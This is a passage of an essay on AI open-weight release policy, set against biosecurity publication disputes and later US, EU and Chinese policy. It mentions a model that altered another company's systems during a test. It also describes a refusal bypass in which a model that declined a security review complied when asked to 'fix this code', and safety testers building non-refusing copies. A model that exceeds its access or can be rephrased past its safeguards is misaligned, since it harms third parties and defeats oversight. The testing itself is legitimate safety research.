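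The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could only give advice, to review both papers. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* (2012), the board had never before recommended restricting a paper, and in 2005 it had supported full publication of work that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. This time it recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Approved scientists and health officials would receive the full versions.

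Board member Michael Osterholm summarized the irreversibility argument as "You can't unring a bell." But permanence was only part of the case. Another member, Arturo Casadevall, at first thought redaction was a slippery slope, but the data and expert analysis convinced him that the experiments were too easy to repeat. In its published explanation, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the board said that the potential harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits of publication.

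Critics questioned both halves of that judgement. The virologist Vincent Racaniello told Zimmer (2011), in *Should the new flu stay secret?*, that results in ferrets could not show how the mutations would affect transmission between people. He thought the paper enabled only more experiments, and that secrecy would shut out unknown scientists who might bring a fresh approach to the problem.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop some H5N1 experiments for 60 days to allow international discussion. They still defended the research as safe and important. The pause eventually lasted a year (Gerald Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025). A pause was easier to accept than censorship, perhaps because it had an end date and the researchers had chosen it themselves.

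### Why the board reversed its advice

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people, most of them academic flu researchers, to Geneva to read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They preferred full publication on public-health grounds and agreed that redaction wasn't viable. Both teams had used familiar methods, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, and nobody had a way to send the details to health laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential.

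Those two objections partly conflict. If experts could easily fill the gaps, redaction would offer little protection, but it would also hinder legitimate experts very little. The objections can both be true only if the people who most needed the details, such as staff at surveillance laboratories in affected countries, were less able to reconstruct them than a capable wrongdoer.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides.

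The majority thought Fouchier's revised paper would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They expected the results to help officials monitor outbreaks and prepare vaccines. They also feared that other countries would see redaction as the United States keeping health information to itself, and would cooperate less.

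The six dissenters thought the same paper would enable misuse soon. They accepted that the data might be useful but doubted that the benefits would arrive quickly, because existing surveillance was poorly equipped to catch a dangerous new strain before it spread. Casadevall and Shenk pointed out during the controversy that scientists usually settle disputes with more experiments, but that no experiment could settle this one.

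The vote was also a weaker endorsement of openness than it looks. NIH director Francis Collins had told the board that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective access quickly, so members had to choose between publishing Fouchier's paper in full and not publishing it at all. Ken Berns, a board member quoted in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012), said that "no agency was willing to take it on". The acting chair, Paul Keim, and several others said afterwards that they would have preferred controlled access. The majority advised Fouchier not to add information that would let someone build a virus with both dangerous properties, and the whole board urged the government to create a secure way of sharing such results in future.

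*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier's paper came with a commentary by Marc Lipsitch, Barry Bloom and colleagues recommending limits on future such research, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Restrict future research on bird flu virus, HSPH experts recommend*.

### Who should decide?

Some of the strongest objections concerned authority. In *The fight over flu* (Fouchier, Osterhaus, Steinbruner and colleagues, 2012), a set of short comments by ten experts, Fouchier and Ab Osterhaus objected to one country dominating a decision that affected everyone, when most of the human deaths had occurred in Asia and the Middle East. They wrote that they weren't questioning the board's recommendations. John Steinbruner, a security specialist, supported restricted access but wanted an international health body to run it, because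 national-security officials would vet scientists by citizenship.

Kwok-Yung Yuen, an infectious-disease specialist in Hong Kong, where H5N1 had first infected people, supported the American recommendation. Yuen accepted that censorship wouldn't stop a determined individual or government, but thought it would allow time to stockpile drugs and vaccines. His case for delay is concrete because he specified how defenders would use the time. Time matters more in biology than in computer security because, as Shevlane and Dafoe noted, society can't distribute a vaccine as easily as a software patch.

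Lynn Klotz and Ed Sylvester thought accidents were more likely than terrorism. They assumed that each of 42 laboratories working on such pathogens had a 1% chance of an escape each year, which makes the yearly chance of at least one escape 34% (1 − 0.99^42). The 1% figure is very rough because it rests on only three escapes, all of the SARS virus. But it shows why redaction didn't satisfy everyone who feared these viruses, since hiding a method from outsiders doesn't prevent accidents at laboratories that already use it.

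The board had a possible conflict of interest, because the NIH had funded the two studies, managed the board and funded some of its members' research. One member, Michael Imperiale, admitted that the risk of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but said he voted according to his conscience. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes a letter Osterholm wrote after the March meeting, in which he complained that officials had arranged a "one-sided" agenda and that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves. The NIH rejected the charge. Many of the experts in this dispute had an interest in publication, unlike the companies that warn about open AI models while selling closed ones.

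The US government responded by moving its review earlier. Under a 2013 framework, officials had to approve certain H5N1 experiments before funding them. The researchers had to show, among other things, that the virus they proposed to make could arise naturally and that they expected to share their results widely. Officials were therefore meant to consider publication before there were any results. Gerald Epstein notes that this framework and its successors covered only government-funded research.

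### Horsepox and knowledge already in print

In January 2018 David Evans's team in Canada published a paper on making horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to the virus that causes smallpox, a disease that vaccination eradicated. Inglesby (2018) argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency, and stronger oversight* that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox and that its benefits didn't justify this.

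Some biologists responded with the marginal-risk argument. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, wrote that the world has many talented scientists who "do not need a blueprint" to use knowledge already in print. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, agreed, citing the publisher's review committee, which found that the study gave no new information specifically enabling someone to create smallpox.

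Noyce and Evans also stressed how hard the work was. It required advanced training and insider knowledge, and published methods leave out details that experts take for granted. This difficulty is a reason to worry less about amateurs, but it also weakens the claim that the paper added nothing. If the separate steps are hard to combine, showing that they work together may be useful even when every step is already public. In a correction to their assessment of the horsepox work, DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) claimed more cautiously that publication "may only provide additional instructive capability to experienced actors".

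Knowledge can also be public without being widely understood. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, objected that media coverage of the horsepox paper had explained its implications to people who would never have read it. A capable language model could go further by finding scattered papers and explaining them to someone without the training to understand them. The fact that information is already available is therefore a weaker argument for releasing a model that supplies expertise than for publishing a paper that assumes readers have it.

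Noyce and Evans preferred to regulate materials instead of knowledge. Canada already made it a crime to possess the smallpox virus, and companies that make DNA checked orders for dangerous sequences. Such controls matter to the AI debate because somebody who gets advice from an open model still has to obtain the materials. But Esvelt warned that this screening didn't cover most of the firms involved in making DNA.

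### Researchers who held back

Some biologists restrain themselves without any rule requiring it. The National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science invited 10,000 life scientists from the association's membership to complete a questionnaire for *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2009). Of the 1,570 (15.7%) who completed it, about 15% said they had already changed their work because they were concerned about misuse.

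Not all of these changes improved safety. Some respondents had avoided certain collaborations. Ronald Atlas, who chaired the survey committee, warned in Inside Defense's *Dual Awareness* that some scientists might be overreacting, for instance by excluding foreigners from their laboratories.

The low response rate makes it risky to apply the 15% to life scientists in general, because people who already cared about misuse may have been more likely to reply. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with the dangerous germs and toxins that the US government regulates, but the National Academies' *Results of the Survey* estimates that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally have been doing so at the time. Past work and confusion about which germs and toxins are regulated probably explain some of that gap.

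Self-restraint also depends on scientists recognising the danger in their own research. Among 82 respondents whose current work fell into one of seven categories that the NSABB had identified for possible review, 30% didn't consider it dual-use research, meaning research that others could use to cause harm. They may have been right, since work in these categories only needed a closer look and wasn't necessarily dual-use. But if oversight relied on scientists to report their own work, any dual-use research they failed to recognise would go unreported.

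A more dramatic case of restraint came in December 2024, when a group of scientists warned against a technology that some of them had been trying to develop. Mirror bacteria would be synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, so they could cause severe infections in people, animals and plants. Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should build such organisms unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. According to a Think Global Health article by two of the 38 signatories, the group included two Nobel laureates and thought mirror bacteria could be possible in 10 to 30 years.

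The group published a long report alongside its warning, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The report discusses how someone might make mirror bacteria as well as why they shouldn't. Publishing it was as irreversible as publishing the H5N1 papers. The signatories evidently judged that researchers can't agree to avoid a danger they haven't heard of, and that anyone who wanted to make mirror bacteria would still need many years to do it.

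The warning shows that experts can accept an irreversibility argument about their own field, but it is weaker evidence that they will keep accepting it. As long as nobody can build mirror bacteria, scientists give up little by promising not to. Accepting the argument will be harder when a laboratory is close to succeeding and has a valuable use in mind.

### Six points of comparison

The table compares the three cases with a typical decision about publishing a leading model's weights.

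| | H5N1 | Horsepox | Mirror life | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it already exist? | Yes, in two laboratories | Yes | No, and probably not for at least a decade | Yes, by the time most developers consider release |
| How specific was the route to harm? | Particular mutations, with disputed effects in people | Indirect, through a related virus | A specific mechanism that nobody had tested | Often vague, sometimes an ability that testers have measured |
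| Who gave the warning? | Government advisers | Outside biosecurity specialists | Scientists in the field | Safety researchers and AI companies, some of which sell closed models |
| What would restraint cost? | Possible help with surveillance and vaccines | A possible vaccine and better research tools | Distant, uncertain benefits | Immediate uses for many people |
| How many groups could act? | A few specialised laboratories | A few highly trained teams | None yet | Few can train a leading model, but many can run one |
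| Who could review it? | The funder, the journals, the NSABB and the WHO | The publisher and four Canadian federal agencies | Funders and scientific bodies | Developers and some government testers |

Mirror life differs from the H5N1 case on nearly every point compared, so three cases can't show which difference made scientists more willing to hold back. Timing is a plausible explanation. NSABB member David Relman complained that the board had to judge the flu papers at "the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute", when the researchers had done the work and were waiting for credit. A company with a finished model is in the same position, because it has spent the money and may have announced a launch. Ruling out a dangerous ability would be easier before training.

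As in biology, arguments about AI release are stronger when they identify a specific danger. Casadevall changed his mind because the experiments looked easy to repeat, and the board later split over whether one paper would enable misuse. An AI developer who hears only that a release is permanent has no comparably specific risk to examine. A test showing that a model helps novices with a particular dangerous task would identify one.

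Who gives the warning probably matters too. Some of the mirror-life signatories had once hoped to do the work they were warning against, which gave other scientists a reason to take them seriously. The closest match in AI would be a warning from people who build open models and would lose something by withholding them.

The comparison with AI models is weakest on how much is lost by withholding and how many people could misuse what is released. A journal could have cut a few pages from a flu paper and left its main finding intact, but a developer can't cleanly remove one ability from a finished general-purpose model, so withholding the weights also withholds everything harmless the model can do. A reader would have needed a specialised laboratory to misuse the H5N1 papers. Someone who downloads a model needs only computers to use it for hacking, though making a pathogen would still require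 a laboratory.

Controlled access is more practical for AI than it was for H5N1. The NSABB wanted it as a compromise between secrecy and full publication, but the plan failed partly because nobody would run the system. AI companies already run such a system whenever they host a closed model, so the H5N1 case doesn't show that controlled access is impossible for AI. Critics of withholding can still ask, as Steinbruner did, who chooses the approved users and whether applicants' nationality will count against them.

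### Restricting biological training data

Developers can come closer to redaction by excluding hazardous data before training. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, an AI model that analyses and generates DNA sequences. EvolutionaryScale similarly filtered viral and toxin data for the open version of its protein model, ESM3. Both organisations took the permanence of release seriously but still published the weights of these models.

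The safeguard works only as long as the missing data are hard to add. Researchers have shown that extra training on viral sequences restores some of the capability Evo 2 lacked. Much of the relevant data is already in public databases, and nobody can recall copies of that data either.

Several researchers have therefore proposed controlling the data itself. Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort pathogen data into five levels by how much each type is expected to contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on it. They also propose rules for newly created data, where restrictions are most likely to work because nobody has distributed it yet. They argue that computing power and programming skill are now so widespread that data may be one of the most effective things left to control.

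Data controls have some support among researchers. Bloomfield and colleagues report that more than 100 endorsed them at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering after voluntarily pausing some of their experiments. But people who attend such a conference and sign its statement aren't a representative sample, and they endorsed controls in principle rather than the five-level proposal. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, discusses that proposal as one safeguard among many, alongside testing before release, access controls and monitoring.

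Data controls would also revive the argument over H5N1. The sequences that might make a model dangerous can help other scientists track outbreaks and design vaccines, and many of those scientists work in the countries where new diseases appear. Somebody would have to decide which scientists have a legitimate need, give them the data securely and stop it from spreading further. In 2012, the NSABB asked the US government to build such a system after finding that it couldn't restrict two papers without one.

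## What happened when the argument reached policymakers?

Governments have mostly treated irreversibility as a reason to test AI models and monitor them closely, and seldom as a reason to ban their release. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, to study models with downloadable weights.

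### Watching instead of restricting

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) drew on 332 public comments. The report concluded that the evidence at the time didn't justify restricting open weights, but didn't rule out the need for restrictions in the future.

NTIA accepted the main premise of the irreversibility argument. It wrote that harms from open models "are difficult to undo once the weights are released", and that a restriction works best before any open model has the ability in question. It concluded that the government needed early warning. It said officials should watch the leading closed models, whose abilities open models tend to acquire later, and decide in advance which findings would lead them to act. Its term for the delay before open models catch up was the "policymaking runway".

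NTIA's approach is a form of option value, but the choice it wanted to keep open was the government's. Officials who restrict nothing now can still restrict a later model, and they can learn from the open ones in the meantime. But each release ends that choice for the model released. NTIA admitted that evidence for a restriction might arrive only after a model with the dangerous ability had been developed or released.

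The plan also depends on the government acting quickly. NTIA published its advice, which contained no binding rules, nine months after Biden's order. Most 2026 estimates put open models about four months behind closed ones. An agency that started work when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability would probably finish too late, unless it already had the testers, thresholds and legal powers. NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to respond to many of these risks and recommended building it.

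In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule didn't cover published weights. The exemption makes some sense, because a licence requirement can't keep foreigners from getting weights that anyone can download. But it also meant that a company that might need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could publish them worldwide without one.

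The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. That August the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the government opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

### California's shutdown duty

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, test for "critical harm" (such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage), and be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

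The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) requires developers to stop only the training and the copies they control. A duty to shut down copies on other people's computers would have amounted to a ban on open weights, because nobody can do that. An early draft referred to computers in the possession of "a person", which a worried reader could take to mean anybody with a copy. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the amendment that narrowed this wording and says legislators never intended the broader meaning.

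The bill's rule on release was a greater threat to open-weight developers. It prohibited a developer from publishing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified copy, would cause or materially enable critical harm. Developers didn't have to be able to recall a released model, but the tests required before release had to consider how other people might modify it, including by removing its safeguards.

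The bill also contained a kind of marginal-risk test. Harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources, such as textbooks and websites. Those sources didn't include other models covered by the bill, so the test would have stopped companies from justifying each release by the previous one.

Researchers were among the bill's opponents. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up World Labs had raised $230 million, wrote in an op-ed that the bill would harm American innovation, as Fortune (2024) reported. Li also objected that developers would hesitate to build on downloaded models that someone might shut down, but the final text gave nobody the power to shut down other people's copies.

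A group at Caltech called it "virtually impossible" to guarantee that no use of a model would cause a catastrophe. Brookings replied in *Misrepresentations of California's AI Safety Bill* that the bill then required only "reasonable assurance" and explicitly did not require certainty. Legislators later changed the standard to "reasonable care". They also protected smaller developers by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to adapt an existing model, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

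These replies don't fully answer the researchers, because the bill could have discouraged some open releases without banning any. A court would have had to decide what counts as reasonable care when strangers modify copies of a model, and a cautious company might have kept its model closed to avoid that uncertainty.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting. Neither objection depends on whether a release can be undone. The first even supports a broader law, because small models are the easiest to copy and run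 in private. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not include a shutdown requirement.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to open models too. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless the model carries systemic risk.

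The Act's preamble uses a mild version of the irreversibility argument, but only to support early notification. It says that developers should tell the EU's AI Office about such models early, and that this matters especially for planned open releases because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

Elsewhere the Act seems to have been written with ordinary products in mind. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. A company can comply if it hosts the model, but not if the model is open and people have already downloaded it. The Commission can still fine the company, so the power to request a recall may make developers more careful before they publish, even if it is nearly useless afterwards.

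### Export controls on a closed model

The most forceful American action so far concerned closed models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

Security specialists objected within days. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* describes an open letter with 42 signatures, including people from Sophos, Adobe, Zoom and NVIDIA. The signatories agreed that the models could find software flaws and write working attacks. But they said other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi 2.7, had comparable abilities, so the order mainly took tools away from defenders.

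Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bug bounty programme, had read the research that prompted the order. The researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the patches. Moussouris concluded that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

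The signatories' claim that attackers lost nothing is too strong. In the British and American government tests that July, even the newer Kimi K3 was far behind the best US models at exploiting flaws. So attackers could probably get similar tools for finding flaws, but not for the hardest attacks. Most of the alternatives in the letter were American closed models, which the government could have restricted as well.

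The episode gave customers a new reason to want weights that nobody can withdraw. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and promised "borderless access". Z.ai must have prepared the model beforehand, so the order can't have caused the release, but it did strengthen the company's sales pitch. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the government gave way after nearly three weeks partly because similar abilities were available elsewhere. Anthropic had also agreed to new safeguards, so the government still gained something.

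The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users never saw its weights or code, and regulators have long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

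The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which would make access resemble a release. But the same rules don't treat sharing a program's machine-readable version with a foreign national as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the original code from it. According to Mayer Brown (2026), a customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown warned that the precedent could affect many companies besides Anthropic.

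### The letter of July 2026

In July, strong results from Moonshot's Kimi model drew attention to Chinese open weights. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, says officials were considering procurement restrictions and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The Commerce Department had also considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access to their technology unless the government granted a licence.

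Microsoft's open letter appeared on 24 July, and its list of supporters grew quickly. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) reports 35 companies at the launch, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 235 by 2 August. A version from early August lists more than 270. OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic never signed.

The Microsoft letter calls the risks of open weights "real and distinct" and says that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still gives three main reasons for not prohibiting open weights: defenders need models as capable as the attackers'; closed models can also be breached, be misused or fail in ways outsiders don't see; and relying on a few providers creates single points of failure.

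The first reason supports giving defenders access, which a company can also do through a hosted service. The June order weakened the case for hosted access because it cut off defenders overnight. The second reason shows that closed models carry risks, but not that they carry as many as open ones. The third is the strongest, since an outage or a government order at one company can affect thousands of other companies at once.

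In the letter, the signatories also ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If this means harm that has already happened to the public, it conflicts with their concession, because a rule that applies only after an open model has hurt people can't do anything about that model. If a test can demonstrate the harm before release, there is no conflict, and the signatories' position is close to that of the company that refused to sign.

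### Amodei's reply

Anthropic published Dario Amodei's reply three days later. Amodei agreed that nobody can withdraw published weights and that safeguards on them are hard to enforce. But he rejected the proposed ban because it would apply to American businesses, and people planning attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

This is a good objection to the ban that officials were considering. The irreversibility argument is about whether to publish a model, whereas the ban would bar Americans from using models that Chinese companies had already published. It would not recall those models or prevent new releases, though it might reduce the Chinese companies' income.

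Amodei most fears authoritarian governments having more powerful models than America's, and he points out that such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret. He wants tighter limits on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation to address that danger. He wants mandatory testing to address cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that escape control. The testing would cover all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and exempt weaker ones.

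He also disputes the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He argues that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model helps an attacker do, but not easily how fast a country would produce and distribute a vaccine, so part of the disagreement would remain.

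"Open and closed alike" also doesn't specify what the tests should measure. A hosted model can pass because its developer monitors users and blocks dangerous requests, but an open model has to be safe even after someone removes its safeguards. A fair test would account for the protections each model will have in use, and open models would probably fail it more often.

Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If the government could block its release, the proposal would be a conditional ban on publishing weights. Otherwise, the developer could publish the model anyway. A conditional ban would apply the irreversibility argument only to models shown to be dangerous. It would also help Anthropic commercially by burdening some of its cheapest competitors, though Amodei denies that this is his aim.

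On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the automation of AI research. By early August, OpenAI had also signed the letter in favour of open weights. The two positions are compatible, because a company can want everyone to develop models more slowly and still not want anyone to stop publishing them.

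### Krikorian's answer

Amodei told Congress in 2023 that open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", in part because nobody can revoke access to it. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed Microsoft's letter, questions whether the power to revoke access is worth much. He replies that revocation "is in the API contract", the agreement under which customers use a hosted model. That contract binds only the company's own customers, and Krikorian says the people Amodei feared "were never customers".

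The first part is correct and important. Anthropic can't withdraw a Moonshot model, and keeping its own models closed doesn't remove the two million open ones on the website Hugging Face. The second part goes too far. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a hacking campaign and the company had banned the group's accounts. The attackers had been customers who could have moved to an open model, but they had presumably chosen Claude because it worked better.

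Krikorian's argument, like the marginal-risk argument, is weakest for a model with a new and dangerous ability, because anyone who wants that ability must become a customer, steal the weights or wait.

Krikorian would rather focus on the software around a model, which determines what the model can see and do. One developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurses' advice line from the same weights. But focusing on this software offers little protection against misuse, because scammers control their own software.

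Krikorian also raises the question of motive. According to Mozilla's figures, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn about 4% of the money, and Krikorian says the loudest safety arguments came when models became cheap. The timing doesn't fit a commercial motive well, since Amodei warned Congress three years earlier and OpenAI warned about GPT-2 four years before that.

### Losing the world's developers

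Competition with China adds a second loss that people describe as hard to reverse. If American companies stop publishing models, developers elsewhere may build on Chinese ones and keep doing so. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares giving the weights away, selling the products around them and controlling the resulting dependence to Huawei's strategy in telecommunications. Schiffer argued in Just Security in August 2026 that export controls can still gain time but no longer determine who leads in AI.

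In the earlier worked example, this makes a Chinese release more likely to cancel the benefit of waiting, and the lost influence adds to the lasting harm from delay. A policymaker who accepts both points can give irreversibility full weight and still conclude that American companies should publish sooner.

It is less clear how long the loss would last. Replacing telephone equipment means sending engineers to thousands of sites, while a company can often switch models by changing some software. For that reason, Krikorian advises developers to keep a second model ready. A Chinese company also cannot withdraw weights that a foreign user has already downloaded, although it can stop publishing new versions. Dependence on Chinese cloud services, or on engineers trained to use one company's tools, would be harder to escape. Unlike a death, the loss of flexibility in all these cases could be partly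 reversed with money and time.

Some of the American alarm is also about trade. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP", and argues that if customers prefer cheaper models, "That is competition, not communism." When officials present a trade dispute as a safety issue, developers can more easily dismiss warnings about biological weapons as trade arguments too.

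Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List by 15 October. It relied instead on narrower measures such as procurement bans.

### Beijing's own controls

The claim that China will publish anyway treats Chinese policy as fixed. In July 2026 Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). One reason was concern about American models such as Mythos.

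Ten days later Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in a speech that some observers took as a promise to keep publishing model weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi also demanded security and control. Webster argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has so far judged the risk acceptable. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change that judgment, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the internet closely.

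On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so like the American rule of January 2025 it does not restrict published weights. It also promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. But if new open releases need even a simple licence, Beijing will be able to block them by refusing to grant one.

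Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November despite the draft. Still, American policymakers shouldn't treat a Chinese release as certain. In the worked example, waiting prevents 50 times as much harm if the probability of a Chinese release is 50% rather than 99%. An agreement with China could therefore strengthen the case for delay more than any new argument about permanence.

### What a restriction could reach

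Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. The table compares the main proposals.

| Restriction | What it could affect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release, with a power to block | New models from developers in the country | Foreign releases, and dangers the tests don't find |
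| Ban on use by companies | Law-abiding businesses | Criminals and foreign users |
| Orders to hosting websites and cloud providers | Easy downloads and rented computers | Private copies, file-sharing networks and models that run on a laptop |
| Limits on chip exports | The training of later models | Models that already exist |
| Limits on foreign access to hosted models | Foreign users of closed models | Anyone who downloads an open model |

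The US government began a voluntary safety review of advanced models in the summer of 2026, and it apparently left out open ones. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls this a mistake. He opposes banning open models as a category but wants to outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test version 1.2 less strictly than 1.1 just because anyone will be able to download it.

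He answers the objection that only outlaws would then have the dangerous models by saying that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material despite imperfect enforcement. People who want an outlawed model would need a website to download it from or a cloud company to run it, and American law can reach both.

That is largely true of the biggest models, which few people can run on their own machines, but less true of small ones. People can also share files without a website hosting them, as they did with LLaMA. A ban like MacCarthy's would keep a dangerous model away from most casual users, but like a revocable licence, it would do more against scams than against terrorism.

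American free-speech law is a further obstacle to restricting model release. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed the State Department's permission to publish an encryption program, and a court held that its source code was protected speech, as Lawfare recounts. Weights are a harder case because people can't read them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law may restrict weights because of what they do, since they generally express nothing. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

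If weights count as speech, the irreversibility argument conflicts with one of the strictest rules in American law. Courts rarely let the government stop harmful speech before publication, and usually prefer to punish it afterward. Advocates of withholding models want the government to act before release because punishment can't bring the weights back.

At least one court has accepted this kind of argument. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, partly because wrongly ruling for the magazine might lead to nuclear war, and nobody could correct that mistake. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

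## Which forms of the argument have changed release decisions?

AI developers have delayed or altered open releases partly because published weights can't be recalled. In the two best-documented recent cases, OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026, the developer still published the weights.

### OpenAI's three-week delay

In July 2025 OpenAI was about to publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Days before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (BGR, *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025). OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August,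 about three weeks later than planned.

Because outsiders can retrain an open model, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that developers of other recent open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe only the version the developer ships. The OpenAI team instead made private copies that almost never refused, and trained them to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

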